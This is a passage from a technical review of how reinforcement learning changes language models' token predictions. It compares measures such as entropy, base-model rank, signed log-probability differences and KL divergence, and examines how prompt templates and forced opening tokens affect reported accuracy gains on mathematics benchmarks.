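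The way RL updates a model also helps explain why its changes are sparse. When training rewards a sampled token, the direct push on that token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. This factor is 0.8 for a token with probability 0.2, but only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar gradient analysis to attribute the sparsity to updates concentrating on low-probability tokens. Where the base model is confident, it rarely samples such tokens, so training has few opportunities to promote them.

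Zhang and colleagues tested whether the base model's uncertainty alone can predict where the two models differ most. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write 16 responses to each of 60 AIME problems and marked the 10% of positions with the highest KL divergence between the two models. They then used AUROC to measure how well various features of the base model's predictions identified those positions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked position scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

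| Feature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Relative position in the response | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| Classifier using six features | 0.969 | 0.980 |

A token's position in the response barely predicted whether the two models would prefer different tokens, even though such differences are more common near the beginning. The base model's confidence was a much better predictor, and combining all six features improved the prediction only slightly.

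Even with an AUROC of 0.98, the classifier produces many false alarms because the marked positions are rare. When it catches 90% of the marked positions, its precision is 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 0.62 on AIME 2025. It would therefore select about 15% to 17% of all positions, and roughly four in ten of those would not be among the most changed. The positions were also marked for high KL divergence, so they can include some where both models prefer the same token and RL only sharpened the prediction.

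The log-probability of the sampled token predicted the mismatch label with an AUROC of 0.993. Zhang and colleagues discount this result because a low log-probability usually means that the base model sampled something other than its top token, which makes a mismatch almost certain whether or not RL changed anything.

The choice of label can also make the link with uncertainty seem weak. Zhang and colleagues labeled the 10% of tokens with the lowest signed log-probability difference (those whose log-probability RL had reduced the most). On 1,324 MATH problems, no single feature predicted this label with an AUROC above 0.63. When they labeled the same data by KL divergence instead, entropy reached 0.95. They consider the signed label noisy because it depends on which token the base model happened to sample. At a sharpening position, for example, the difference is +0.34 if that token was "So"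 and −3.00 if it was "Wait".

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that the signed difference in a token's log-probability (RL minus base) separates the base model's text from the RL model's, while entropy and the size of the divergence do not. Some separation is guaranteed, because for text sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, the average signed difference equals KL(RL, base) on RL text and minus KL(base, RL) on base text.

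### Changes where the base model was confident

RL can change confident predictions as well as uncertain ones. In *Sparse but Critical*, positions where the DAPO model had a JS divergence above 0.1 from its base covered a wide range of base-model entropy, including many where the base model had been confident. The SimpleRL model's large changes were more concentrated at positions where the base model had been uncertain.

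The training recipe seems to cause part of this difference. Two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B used different clipping limits, 20% and 28%. The base model was confident at a larger share of the high-divergence positions in the 28% run than in the 20% run. Where the base model is confident, any alternative token starts with a very low probability. If that probability rose by exactly the limit each round, the token would need 22 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5 with the 20% limit and 16 with the 28% limit.

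The source of the scored text may also partly explain why this result looks different from those of Akgül and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. *Sparse but Critical* scored responses written by the RL models, which can contain contexts where the base model gives a different token high probability. The other two entropy analyses used text written by the base model. But the source of the text cannot fully explain the contrast between DAPO and SimpleRL, since the RL model wrote the responses in both cases.

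The larger shifts that Xing and colleagues found at low entropy are harder to interpret because they occur in the image and question given to a multimodal model, not in its reasoning. The paper's plots also rescale the divergences within each layer, so they show which positions in a layer changed more than others, but not whether the changes were large. RL rewards the tokens that a model generates, not its predictions about the image or question, so changes at input positions are probably side effects of training.

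An experiment in the same paper suggests that these low-entropy shifts contributed little to accuracy. Xing and colleagues restored some of the starting model's activations (the internal values a model computes for each token) in two RL-trained models and measured accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Restoring the low-entropy activations changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.2 percentage points, while restoring the high-entropy ones lowered it by 0.5 to 4.0 points.

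## Base-model rank and probability of the tokens RL chooses

When RL changes a model's most probable token, the new token may have been a close second under the base model or one that the base model almost never writes. The disagreement rate counts each case as one change, while base rank, a token's place in the base model's ordering by probability, distinguishes the two cases. Rank shift is the difference between a token's ranks under the two models. At a switching position in the invented example, "Wait" has base rank 2 and ranks first under the RL model, so its rank shift is 1.

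Akgül and colleagues argue that RL only selects among continuations the base model already had. If the tokens RL promotes mostly ranked second or third in the base model's distribution, that supports their argument, at least for single steps.

### Which tokens, and at which positions

A study can look up the base rank of the RL model's top token or of the token the RL model sampled. At a sharpening position, the RL model's top token is "So", with base rank 1. Its samples at that position have an average base rank of 1.04, because the RL model occasionally draws "Wait" or something rarer, and the base model's own samples average 1.42. Over all 100 positions, the average is about 1.11 for text from the base model and 1.05 for text from the RL model. RL text can look closer to the base model's preferences than the base model's own text does, only because the RL model is more confident. Perplexity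 has the same problem. Ranking the top token avoids it, and the two studies with the most detailed rank figures both do so.

The choice of positions matters even more. In the example, the RL model's top token has an average base rank of 1.04 over all positions and exactly 2 at the positions where the top token changed. The first average is close to 1 mostly because RL rarely changes the top token, and only the second describes the changes.

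A few large shifts can also distort an average rank shift. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports an average shift of 0.98 places for an RL-trained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and a much larger one for its SFT counterpart. Shifts are whole numbers, so an average below 1 means that some positions had no shift. If 97% of positions had none, the remaining 3% would have moved by about 33 places on average. The average would also be 0.98 if 999 out of 1,000 positions kept their top token and the last took one from rank 981. The exact rank means little that far down, because thousands of tokens have tiny, nearly equal probabilities. The share of chosen tokens that were in the base model's top three or five is a more stable measure.

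### Promoted tokens on text from the base model

Akgül and colleagues looked only at positions where the top token changed, on the base model's greedy answers to MATH-500. The RL model's top token had an average base rank between 2.14 and 2.39. Since a changed token can't have a base rank below 2, these averages imply that most of the promoted tokens were the base model's second choice:

| Base model and RL algorithm | Mean base rank at changed positions | Share at rank 2, at least | Share outside the base top five |
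|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.30 | 70% | about 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 2.14 | 86% | about 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 2.39 | 61% | about 3% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.25 | 75% | about 1% |

The third column is calculated from the second. Changed tokens are at rank 2 at best, and the rest are at rank 3 or below, so an average rank of 2.14 means that at most 14% of them are not at rank 2. The last column is the paper's count of "shifted" positions divided by the total number of changed positions.

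The exceptions noted earlier, at 0.01% to 0.12% of all positions, contradict the abstract's claim that the promoted token always lies within the base model's top five. They are few, but the paper argues that RL introduces no new tokens, so it should examine the positions where new tokens are most likely to be found.

The top-five cutoff is a convention. Lin and colleagues used the top three in their study of chat training, so part of the gap between their 7.8% of "shifted" tokens for Llama 2 and the 0.01% to 0.12% here comes from their stricter cutoff.

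### Promoted tokens where the models diverge most

*Sparse but Critical* reports how highly the base model ranked the RL model's top tokens at positions in RL-written text where the JS divergence exceeds 0.1. Around 30% of these tokens were also the base model's top tokens. More than 80% were in the base model's top three for the DAPO model, and more than 90% for the SimpleRL model.

These results include the 30% of positions where the top token stayed the same, which makes the changes look more conservative than they are. About 70 of every 100 positions have a new top token. For DAPO, at least 50 of those 70 tokens ranked second or third in the base model, and up to 20 ranked fourth or lower. So as many as two in seven of the tokens that DAPO moved to the top may have come from outside the base model's top three. For SimpleRL, the limit is about one in seven.

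The average ranks from Akgül and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Every changed token has a base-model rank of at least 2, and a token ranked fourth or lower exceeds that minimum by at least two places. At most 7% to 15% of the changed tokens in their GRPO models, and at most 20% in the PPO model, can therefore have ranked that low. The SimpleRL result is compatible with these limits. DAPO may choose lower-ranked tokens, which would fit its looser clipping limit and lack of a KL penalty. However, the two papers also differ in the text they score and in how they select positions. A threshold on divergence leaves out near-ties, where the new top token almost always ranked second in the base model.

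The same paper measures top-k overlap, the fraction of the k most probable tokens that the two models have in common. At a switching position in the example, the overlap is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, because "So" and "Wait" have only traded places. In the real models, overlap also rises sharply from k = 1 to k = 2. It then stays above 80% on average for SimpleRL and is slightly lower for DAPO. So at most of the strongly changed positions, RL has largely reordered a short list of tokens that both models share.

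Overlap gives every token on the list equal weight, so a high overlap is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Sparse but Critical* gives an example from two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For small k, the run with the 28% clipping limit had less overlap with the base model than the run with the 20% limit. For larger k the order reversed, and some of the third-ranked tokens in the 20% run came from far down the base model's list. The paper suggests that these tokens hardly matter. The model from the 20% run put nearly all its probability on its first one or two tokens, so the third may have had almost none.

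### What a rank leaves out

A token's rank sets an upper limit on its probability but no lower one. The token at rank 2 can have a probability of at most 0.5, and the token at rank k at most 1/k. Below that, almost anything is possible:

| Base model's prediction | Token chosen by the RL model | Base rank | Base probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie between two tokens | The second | 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
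| Almost certain of one token | The second | 2 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Thirty roughly equal options | The twentieth | 20 | 0.03 | 3.51 |

The third choice looks the most surprising by rank, but the second has the lowest base-model probability, at one in a thousand.

Yue and colleagues found that RL text has low perplexity under the base model. Akgül and colleagues use their ranks to explain this, arguing that the promoted tokens were already plausible candidates. Rank alone can't show that, because a rank-2 token can have a low probability, as in the second row of the table. Their entropy results partly support the explanation, since the changes were mostly at positions where the base model was uncertain, and its second choice usually has a substantial probability there. But the average could include some positions like the one in the second row, and the paper's main text gives no base probabilities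 for the promoted tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* reports that, at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, about 5% of the DAPO model's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01, while the share for SimpleRL was nearly zero. The threshold should exclude few cases where a token rises from below 0.01 to the top, because raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 produces a JS divergence of at least 0.19 nats, whatever happens to the other tokens.

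The paper concludes that RL rarely promotes tokens that the base model considered highly unlikely. The evidence supports this well as a claim about the share of tokens, but the number of such tokens can still be large. If a response has 4,000 tokens and 10% of them are above the threshold, then 5% of those 400, or about 20 tokens, had a base probability below 0.01, though many of them may only affect layout or phrasing.

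### Rare promotions

Like the disagreement rate, counts of ranks and probabilities give every change equal weight, so a few rare promotions of unlikely tokens could matter more than their share suggests. *Sparse but Critical* acknowledges that these promotions may contribute to better reasoning, and notes that the better-performing models make more of them. This is weak evidence, because DAPO and SimpleRL differ in many other ways. The comparison of clipping limits is better controlled, but it shows only that the 28% limit led to more promotions of tokens with very low base probability, not that those promotions improved reasoning.

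*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* tests the importance of unlikely tokens more directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO while using top-p sampling to exclude the least likely tokens from the responses generated during training. Even a mild filter (p = 0.95) lowered final performance substantially, and stricter filters lowered it further.

At an uncertain position in the invented example, a filter of 0.95 would remove only "other" (2%) and leave "Wait" available. If RL needed only second choices like "Wait", such a mild filter should have done little harm. The result suggests that RL makes some use of the tail of the distribution. It doesn't show that the useful tokens were unlikely under the base model, because the filter applies to the current model at each stage of training. The filter may also have done harm in another way, for example by making the responses to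 each problem too similar for the reward to distinguish between them.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a small number of choices could have a large effect. After a short round of SFT to teach the answer format, they trained models with PPO on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. They sorted the responses by reasoning pattern, such as whether the model checked each step or only the end result. After RL, the models used the more successful patterns more often. Chen and colleagues then had models continue from partial responses that already followed a given pattern. On some tasks, especially a puzzle about reaching a target number by addition and subtraction, each pattern's success rate was nearly the same before and after RL, so most of the improvement on those tasks came from choosing a better pattern.

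A later version of this work, *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, adds a token-level analysis and concludes that RL mainly optimizes a sparse subset of critical tokens, which changes how often the model uses each pattern. *Sparse but Critical* describes that analysis as based on rank shifts. If a few early tokens determine which pattern a response follows, their ranks are a poor measure of their importance. Choosing the second-ranked token at such a point could redirect the whole solution, while a token ranked 50th elsewhere could be a synonym for the top-ranked one.

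### Likely tokens in an unlikely response

The earlier case of twenty choices, each with a base probability of 0.2, showed that a response made of plausible tokens can be very improbable. This can happen even when every token is the base model's first or second choice. It is not unusual for the base model to write many second choices. In the invented example, it chooses a token other than its top one at about 8% of positions, or some 500 times in 6,500 tokens.

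The base model would rarely take its second choice as often as the RL model does. At the example's rate of four switching positions per hundred, 6,500 tokens contain 260 of them. The RL model writes "Wait" at about 247 of these positions, and the base model at about 52. If the positions are independent, the chance of the base model reaching 247 is less than $10^{-150}$. This probability covers every response with that many uses of "Wait", regardless of the rest of the text. Yet every token involved is the base model's first or second choice, with a base probability of at least 0.2.

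The base model might still solve the same problems, since a handful of second looks in the right places could be enough.

### The signed log-probability difference

Base rank and base probability describe where a token started. The signed log-probability difference describes what RL did to it:

$$\Delta \log p(y_t) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

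The log of a token's probability under the RL model divided by its probability under the base model is positive if RL made the token more likely and negative if RL made it less likely. For a token drawn from the RL model, this log-ratio equals Schulman's k1 estimator of KL divergence. The estimator is useful only when averaged over many tokens, but here we are interested in the value for each token.

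*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares it with two kinds of measure that have no direction, each model's entropy and the KL divergence in both orders. The study covers three pairs of models: Qwen2.5-32B before and after DAPO, the same base model before and after PPO, and Qwen3-14B-Base before and after GRPO. Each model generated 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem at top-p 0.7. The researchers plotted separate histograms of each measure for the base model's text and the RL model's text.

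The two histograms were nearly identical for entropy and KL divergence. Most values of the signed difference were again close to zero, but the RL model's text had a long tail of positive values and the base model's text had a long tail of negative ones. This happened with all three pairs.

The paper's explanation is that entropy and divergence measure the size of a change and ignore its direction. Both depend only on the distributions after the prefix, so they are the same whichever token comes next. The signed difference depends on that token, as the invented example shows:

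| Position and token | Signed difference | Chance in base text | Chance in RL text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, "Wait" | +1.56 | 20% | 95% |
| Switching, "So" | −2.86 | 70% | 4% |
| Sharpening, "So" | +0.34 | 70% | 98% |
| Sharpening, "Wait" | −3.00 | 20% | 1% |

If both models' texts contain the same mix of positions, their KL histograms must be identical. The signed differences diverge between the two sets of texts because each model tends to write tokens that it gives a higher probability than the other model does. At top-p 0.7, the study's setting, the base model would always write "So" at switching positions and the RL model would always write "Wait".

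Any two different models should show some separation, so the opposite tails are not evidence about reasoning. The matching KL histograms are more informative because two different models would not necessarily produce them. They suggest that the two models disagree about as often on the base model's text as on the RL model's text. However, the plots use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes even a 50% difference in counts hard to see. The match may not be exact or hold for every pair of models, since the share of divergent positions in the earlier SimpleRL figures appeared to be several times higher on text written mostly by the base model.

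KL divergence can still be a good measure of change even though it doesn't separate the two texts. It measures how much two distributions differ after a prefix, so a histogram of it can't identify which model wrote the text. The signed difference also shows which of the written tokens RL made more likely and which it made less likely. Using the signed difference to choose which of the base model's tokens to replace with the RL model's matched the RL model's accuracy with fewer replacements than using divergence or entropy.

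The tokens with the largest positive differences were mostly words for steps in solving a problem, such as "combine", "break" and "simplify", or for turns in the argument, such as "wait" and "think". When the researchers grouped the DAPO model's tokens by signed difference, those in the highest groups had clearly lower probabilities than other tokens under both models. Their base-model probabilities had to be low because a probability can't exceed 1, so a token with a difference of 2 must have had a base probability of at most 0.14. Their low probabilities under the RL model are more informative, because they imply that many of the tokens RL raised most are still far from certain, unlike "Wait" in the invented example.

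The measure is a difference of logarithms, so it also gives a lot of weight to changes in small probabilities. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a difference of +2.30, even though the RL model still almost never writes it. The difference is only +0.64 for a token that rises from 0.50 to 0.95, which the RL model now writes almost every time. Reporting the base probability next to the signed difference distinguishes these cases, because the RL model's probability can be calculated from the two.

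## Prompt templates and the opening tokens of a response

A model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding tokens, including the prompt, so any measured distance between two models holds only for the prompt used to measure it. Researchers usually put each question in a prompt template, which surrounds it with fixed wording and special tokens.

Small details in a prompt template can change what the model writes first. Wang and colleagues used a template that ends with an instruction to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:". The instruction has no final period, so Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, often begins its response by finishing the sentence. Its most likely first token is a period with a line break (probability 0.38), then a period with a paragraph break (0.24). The token "and", which would extend the instruction, has probability 0.145.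 Under another template, which ends in "Solution:", the same model is most likely to begin with "The" (0.18) or "We" (0.10). KL divergence at the first position therefore measures changes in the probabilities of quite different tokens under the two templates.

### Which prompt to give each model

A study can give both models the template from RL training, give both some other prompt, or give each model the prompt that suits it best.

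| Prompts | Question answered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both models under the RL training template | How much did the model change in the setting where it was trained? | The result includes the repair of any damage the template does to the base model |
| Both models under another prompt | How far do the changes carry over? | The result depends on which other prompt the researcher picks |
| Each model under its best prompt | What does RL add beyond good prompting? | The models no longer share a prefix, so token-level differences mix the effects of prompt and training |

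Wang and colleagues' results for Olmo-3-32B on MATH-500 show how much the prompt template and opening tokens can affect accuracy. They trained the model with GRPO under the "Answer:" template, then tested it and its base model under both templates. They also tested both models with the first one or two tokens of the response forced.

| Comparison | Base model | RL model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
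| Both under the training template | 69.8% | 89.7% | 19.9 |
| Both under the other template | 46.0% | 54.3% | 8.3 |
| Each under its best tested template and opening | 91.5% | 92.4% | 0.9 |

Both models scored highest with the "Solution:" template and a forced paragraph break, which for the RL model was followed by a forced "Okay". Without forced openings, both did best under the training template, and the gap was again 19.9 points. RL's gain therefore nearly disappears only if the forced opening counts as part of the prompt. Scores above 90% also leave little room for improvement, so harder problems might separate the two models more.

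### Templates that lower the base model's accuracy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how templates affect base models before any RL. The R1 template, from DeepSeek's work on its reasoning model R1, describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The Qwen-Math template uses chat markers and an instruction to reason step by step. They also tried four worked examples before the question, and the bare question with nothing around it. These are the average accuracies of two base models on five mathematics benchmarks:

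| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues report in their summary that Qwen2.5 models score about 60% higher, in relative terms, without a template than with four worked examples (38.2% versus 23.8% for the larger model). The relative gain over the Qwen-Math template is 44%. They suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar format.

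However, a bare question is not a neutral prompt for every model. Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer a question, rather than continue its text, when the prompt used the R1 template. Given only the bare question, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of all the models.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a variant of GRPO under the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached an average accuracy of about 40%. Compared with the starting values in the table, accuracy rose by about 32 points under the R1 template, 16 under the Qwen-Math template and 7 with no template. They conclude that a poorly matched template destroys ability that RL then rebuilds, and that claims of large gains from RL alone deserve more caution.

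Results from different sets of training questions support this reading. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions led to lower accuracy. But the best run with the Qwen-Math template used only GSM8K's grade-school problems and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder benchmarks. These problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics.

These experiments measured accuracy, so what they mean for KL divergence is an inference. Let $T$ be the training template, and average over the responses the RL model writes under $T$. The divergence then splits into two parts:

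$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid T, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid T, x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid T, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid T, x)}\right].$$

The left side is the usual KL(RL, base) under the training template. The first term on the right is the RL model's divergence from the base model when the base model sees only the bare question. The last term involves only the base model's probabilities. It is positive if the template makes the RL model's text less likely under the base model, and negative if it makes that text more likely.

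For example, suppose the base model gives a sensible first word a probability of 0.60 after the bare question but only 0.05 after the template, and RL raises it to 0.90 under the template. The log ratio for that word is log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89 nats. Of this, 2.48 nats come from raising the probability back to 0.60, which reverses the template's effect, and only 0.41 come from raising it further to 0.90. To compute this split, researchers only need to score the RL model's responses once more with the base model, using the bare question as the prompt.

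The repair can improve accuracy a lot while adding little to the total KL divergence. In the GRPO run by Zhang and colleagues, the share of responses without a valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7% over training. If RL had only shifted probability from these responses to ones with a valid answer, the KL divergence would be about 0.4 nats per response. The divergence is much larger if the template also affects wording or layout throughout the response, because the differences add up over thousands of tokens.

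### Prompts in published comparisons

In the perplexity study by Yue and colleagues, both models responded to the same prompt. This makes the comparison fair in that neither model gets extra instructions, but the prompt can still suit one model better than the other.

Zhang and colleagues also gave both models the same prompt, but it differed from the one used in RL training. The training prompt was a single user message that asked for a last line of the form "Answer:". For evaluation, they used Qwen's chat template with a system message and asked for the final answer in a LaTeX box. Their disagreement rate of about 4% therefore reflects changes that carried over to a different prompt. The rate under the training prompt could be higher or lower.

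This evaluation template also affected where the models disagreed. In the responses that combined the two models' tokens, the first token came from the RL model in all 1,920 cases and was always "Alright". The base model's most likely first token was "To" in 51.5% of cases and "Assistant" in 42.8%. "Assistant" is a role name in the chat format, so for roughly 51 of the 120 problems, the base model's most likely first token continued the template instead of starting a solution. This hardly affects the disagreement rate, because a response contained about 250 disagreements, but it matters much more for any claim about what the opening contributes.

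Wang and colleagues report accuracy under trained and untrained prompts for several models. In each of the four pairs below, RL raised accuracy on MATH-500 less under the prompt that the model had not seen in training:

| Model | Gain under the training template (points) | Gain under the other template (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 32.8 | 17.6 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 19.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.5 | 15.0 |
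| Qwen3-14B | 14.6 | 3.0 |

Under a template not used in RL training, Qwen3-4B kept about three-quarters of its gain and Qwen3-14B only a fifth, so the amount that carries over varies by model. A model that loses accuracy under an untrained template may still be able to solve the problems. Forcing the RL version of Olmo-3-32B to begin with a paragraph break and "Okay" raised its accuracy under the untrained template from 54.3% to 92.4%. Under the training template, the same kind of opening made almost no difference (89.7% without it and 89.8% with it). RL seems to have taught the model to begin well mainly after the prompt it saw in training.

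If the change in behavior is this specific to a prompt, the KL divergence at the start of the response probably is too. A model could look far from its base under the training template and much closer under another. The divergence could also be just as large under the other template but less useful. Researchers would need to measure it under at least two prompts to distinguish these cases.

Differences between templates also make it hard to compare accuracy across papers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated seven RL models with the same answer checker, matched sampling limits and a shared family of prompts. Of the 14 new scores, eight were lower than the published ones and six were higher. The largest drop was for Open-RS3-1.5B on AIME 2024, from 46.7% to 30.9%. The DAPO model's score on the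 same benchmark rose from 50.0% to 51.6%.

Tu and colleagues attribute the gaps between the original and retested scores to different sampling budgets, scoring rules, templates and dataset versions. They say that templates and dataset versions shift accuracy by several points, but the experiment does not isolate the template's effect because all of these factors changed together. Their explanation for STILL-3-1.5B also seems doubtful. The model scored 39.3% in the original report and 31.5% in the new test, which they attribute to the original's use of 64 samples per problem. But averaging 64 samples estimates the same quantity as a single sample, with less noise, so it can't inflate the score. The prompt, dataset version or decoding settings are more likely causes. The table covers only RL models, so it does not show how much the gap between each model and its base would change in the new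 test.

### Splitting the divergence after the opening

The chain rule makes it possible to separate the opening of a response from the rest. Let $c$ be the first two tokens and $y$ the continuation. Then the KL divergence of the whole response is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(c \mid x), \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(c \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x, c), \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x, c)\big)\right],$$

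where the prompt $x$ now includes the template. The opening term measures how differently the two models begin. The continuation term measures how differently they carry on after the same beginning, averaged over the RL model's openings.

Wang and colleagues found that per-position KL divergence peaks at the first two tokens and then drops sharply. In their measurements, RL raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B opens with a paragraph break and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 (the paragraph-break token also contains the missing period). For Qwen3-14B, it raised the probability of opening with "Alright" and a comma from 0.04 to 0.58. Pooling all other openings into one category shows that the opening term of the KL divergence is at least 0.7 nats for Olmo and 1.2 nats for Qwen.

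These amounts are small compared with what thousands of later tokens can add, so most of the total divergence may still come after the opening.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the opening affects accuracy by prefilling, which means supplying the first tokens of the response and letting the model generate the rest. Prefilling the two-token opening raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL model. The weights stayed the same, and the supplied tokens contained no instruction or worked example.

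Prefilling also shows how loosely KL divergence is tied to accuracy. The prefilled base model differs from the ordinary one only in its opening, so its continuation term is zero. Its KL divergence from the base model is just the negative log-probability of the supplied tokens. The following figures for Olmo-3-7B come from a smaller run with four responses per problem, and the divergence is calculated from the average probability of each opening:

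| Supplied opening | Base probability | KL from base (nats per response) | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 41.5% |
| Period and line break | 0.38 | 1.0 | 26.2% |
| Period and paragraph break | 0.24 | 1.4 | 76.6% |
| Period, paragraph break and "Okay" | 0.14 | 2.0 | 76.9% |
| "Okay" alone | 0.000013 | 11.3 | 74.9% |

A change of 1.0 nats lowers accuracy by 15 points, and a change of 1.4 nats raises it by 35 points. Beginning a response directly with "Okay" moves the model much further from its base than beginning with a paragraph break, but the result is about the same.

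The other measures would hardly change either. With the full opening supplied, responses averaged about 6,700 tokens, so 2.0 nats comes to 0.0003 nats per token, less than the numerical noise of 0.0008 that Yu and colleagues measured on another model. The top token changes only at the first position, where the paragraph break typically ranks second in the base model. After the break, "Okay" is already the base model's top token. The disagreement rate would therefore be about 0.015%, and the changed token would have a base rank of 2. Accuracy could thus rise by 35 percentage points with almost no change in any of these averages.

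### Swapping openings between the models

Wang and colleagues also had one model write the opening and the other continue it. The two possible combinations correspond closely to the two terms of the chain rule. If the RL model writes the opening and the base model continues, the response reflects only the change in the opening. If the base model writes the opening and the RL model continues, the response reflects only the change in the continuation, measured on the base model's openings.

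| Opening by | Continuation by | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |

For this model and benchmark, the opening accounts for the whole gain. But the opening could be much longer than two tokens, because the switch came two tokens after the first blank line. If the base model finished its answer without a blank line, the RL model would have had nothing to continue, which may have lowered the 43.7% figure. Still, the RL model evidently wrote a good deal of text, because the average response grew from 4,625 to 8,380 tokens.

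A training experiment gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues ran GRPO with the opening supplied in every response and excluded those tokens from the training objective, so training could improve only the continuation. The Olmo model started at the accuracy that ordinary RL reached after about 100 steps, and Qwen3-14B started at the accuracy that ordinary RL reached after about 50. Further training added little to either model's accuracy. The runs were short, at 300 steps on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, and updated only small added matrices instead of all the weights. A longer run on harder problems could change the continuations more.

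Longer responses don't fully explain the effect of the opening. The full opening increased the average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced roughly twice as many tokens and scored below the base model with no opening. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, the opening still helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Arbitrary tokens didn't work. Five random two-token openings gave accuracies between 27% and 42%.

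### How much of the gain the opening recovers

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller effect on AIME problems. Forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to begin its responses with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.00% to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from RL. Forcing "Alright, I" gave 11.61%. The base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.26% across their runs, so the 35% figure is quite uncertain.

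The difficulty of the problems explains part of the difference between the two studies. In the results from Wang and colleagues for Olmo-3-7B, the share of the RL gain that the opening recovers is much smaller on the hardest benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with opening | RL model | Share of RL gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
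| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |

The 49% on AIME 2024 is not far from 35%, given the noise. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the opening tokens recovered at least 96% of the gain for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, AMC 23 and both AIME sets. The Qwen3-14B RL model came from one of the short runs on MATH problems, so there was less gain to recover. The Allen Institute had released the Olmo RL model in the table separately.

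Zhang and colleagues used the RL model's usual first word as the opening, while Wang and colleagues searched for an opening without looking at the RL model or any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the base model was most likely to write, sampled 16 responses with each opening to 30 training problems, and chose the opening that led to the most agreement among the final answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings they tested on MATH-500.

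For Qwen3-4B-Base, which Zhang and colleagues studied, this search selected "To determine" under the "Solution:" template. This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.9% to 71.5%, compared with 75.4% after RL. RL under that template raised the probability of beginning with "To" from 0.20 to 0.58. In the other study, RL from the same base model instead replaced "To" with "Alright" as the top token in about half of the responses. Two RL runs from one base model can therefore make different openings common, and the KL divergence at the first position may partly reflect which opening happened to become common in a run.

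The 35% has two possible explanations. "Alright" may lead to better reasoning, or it may simply stop the base model from writing "Assistant" and continuing the chat format. Forcing "To" on every response would help separate these explanations. If "To" worked about as well, much of the benefit would come from repairing the template.

### Why openings work for some models and not others

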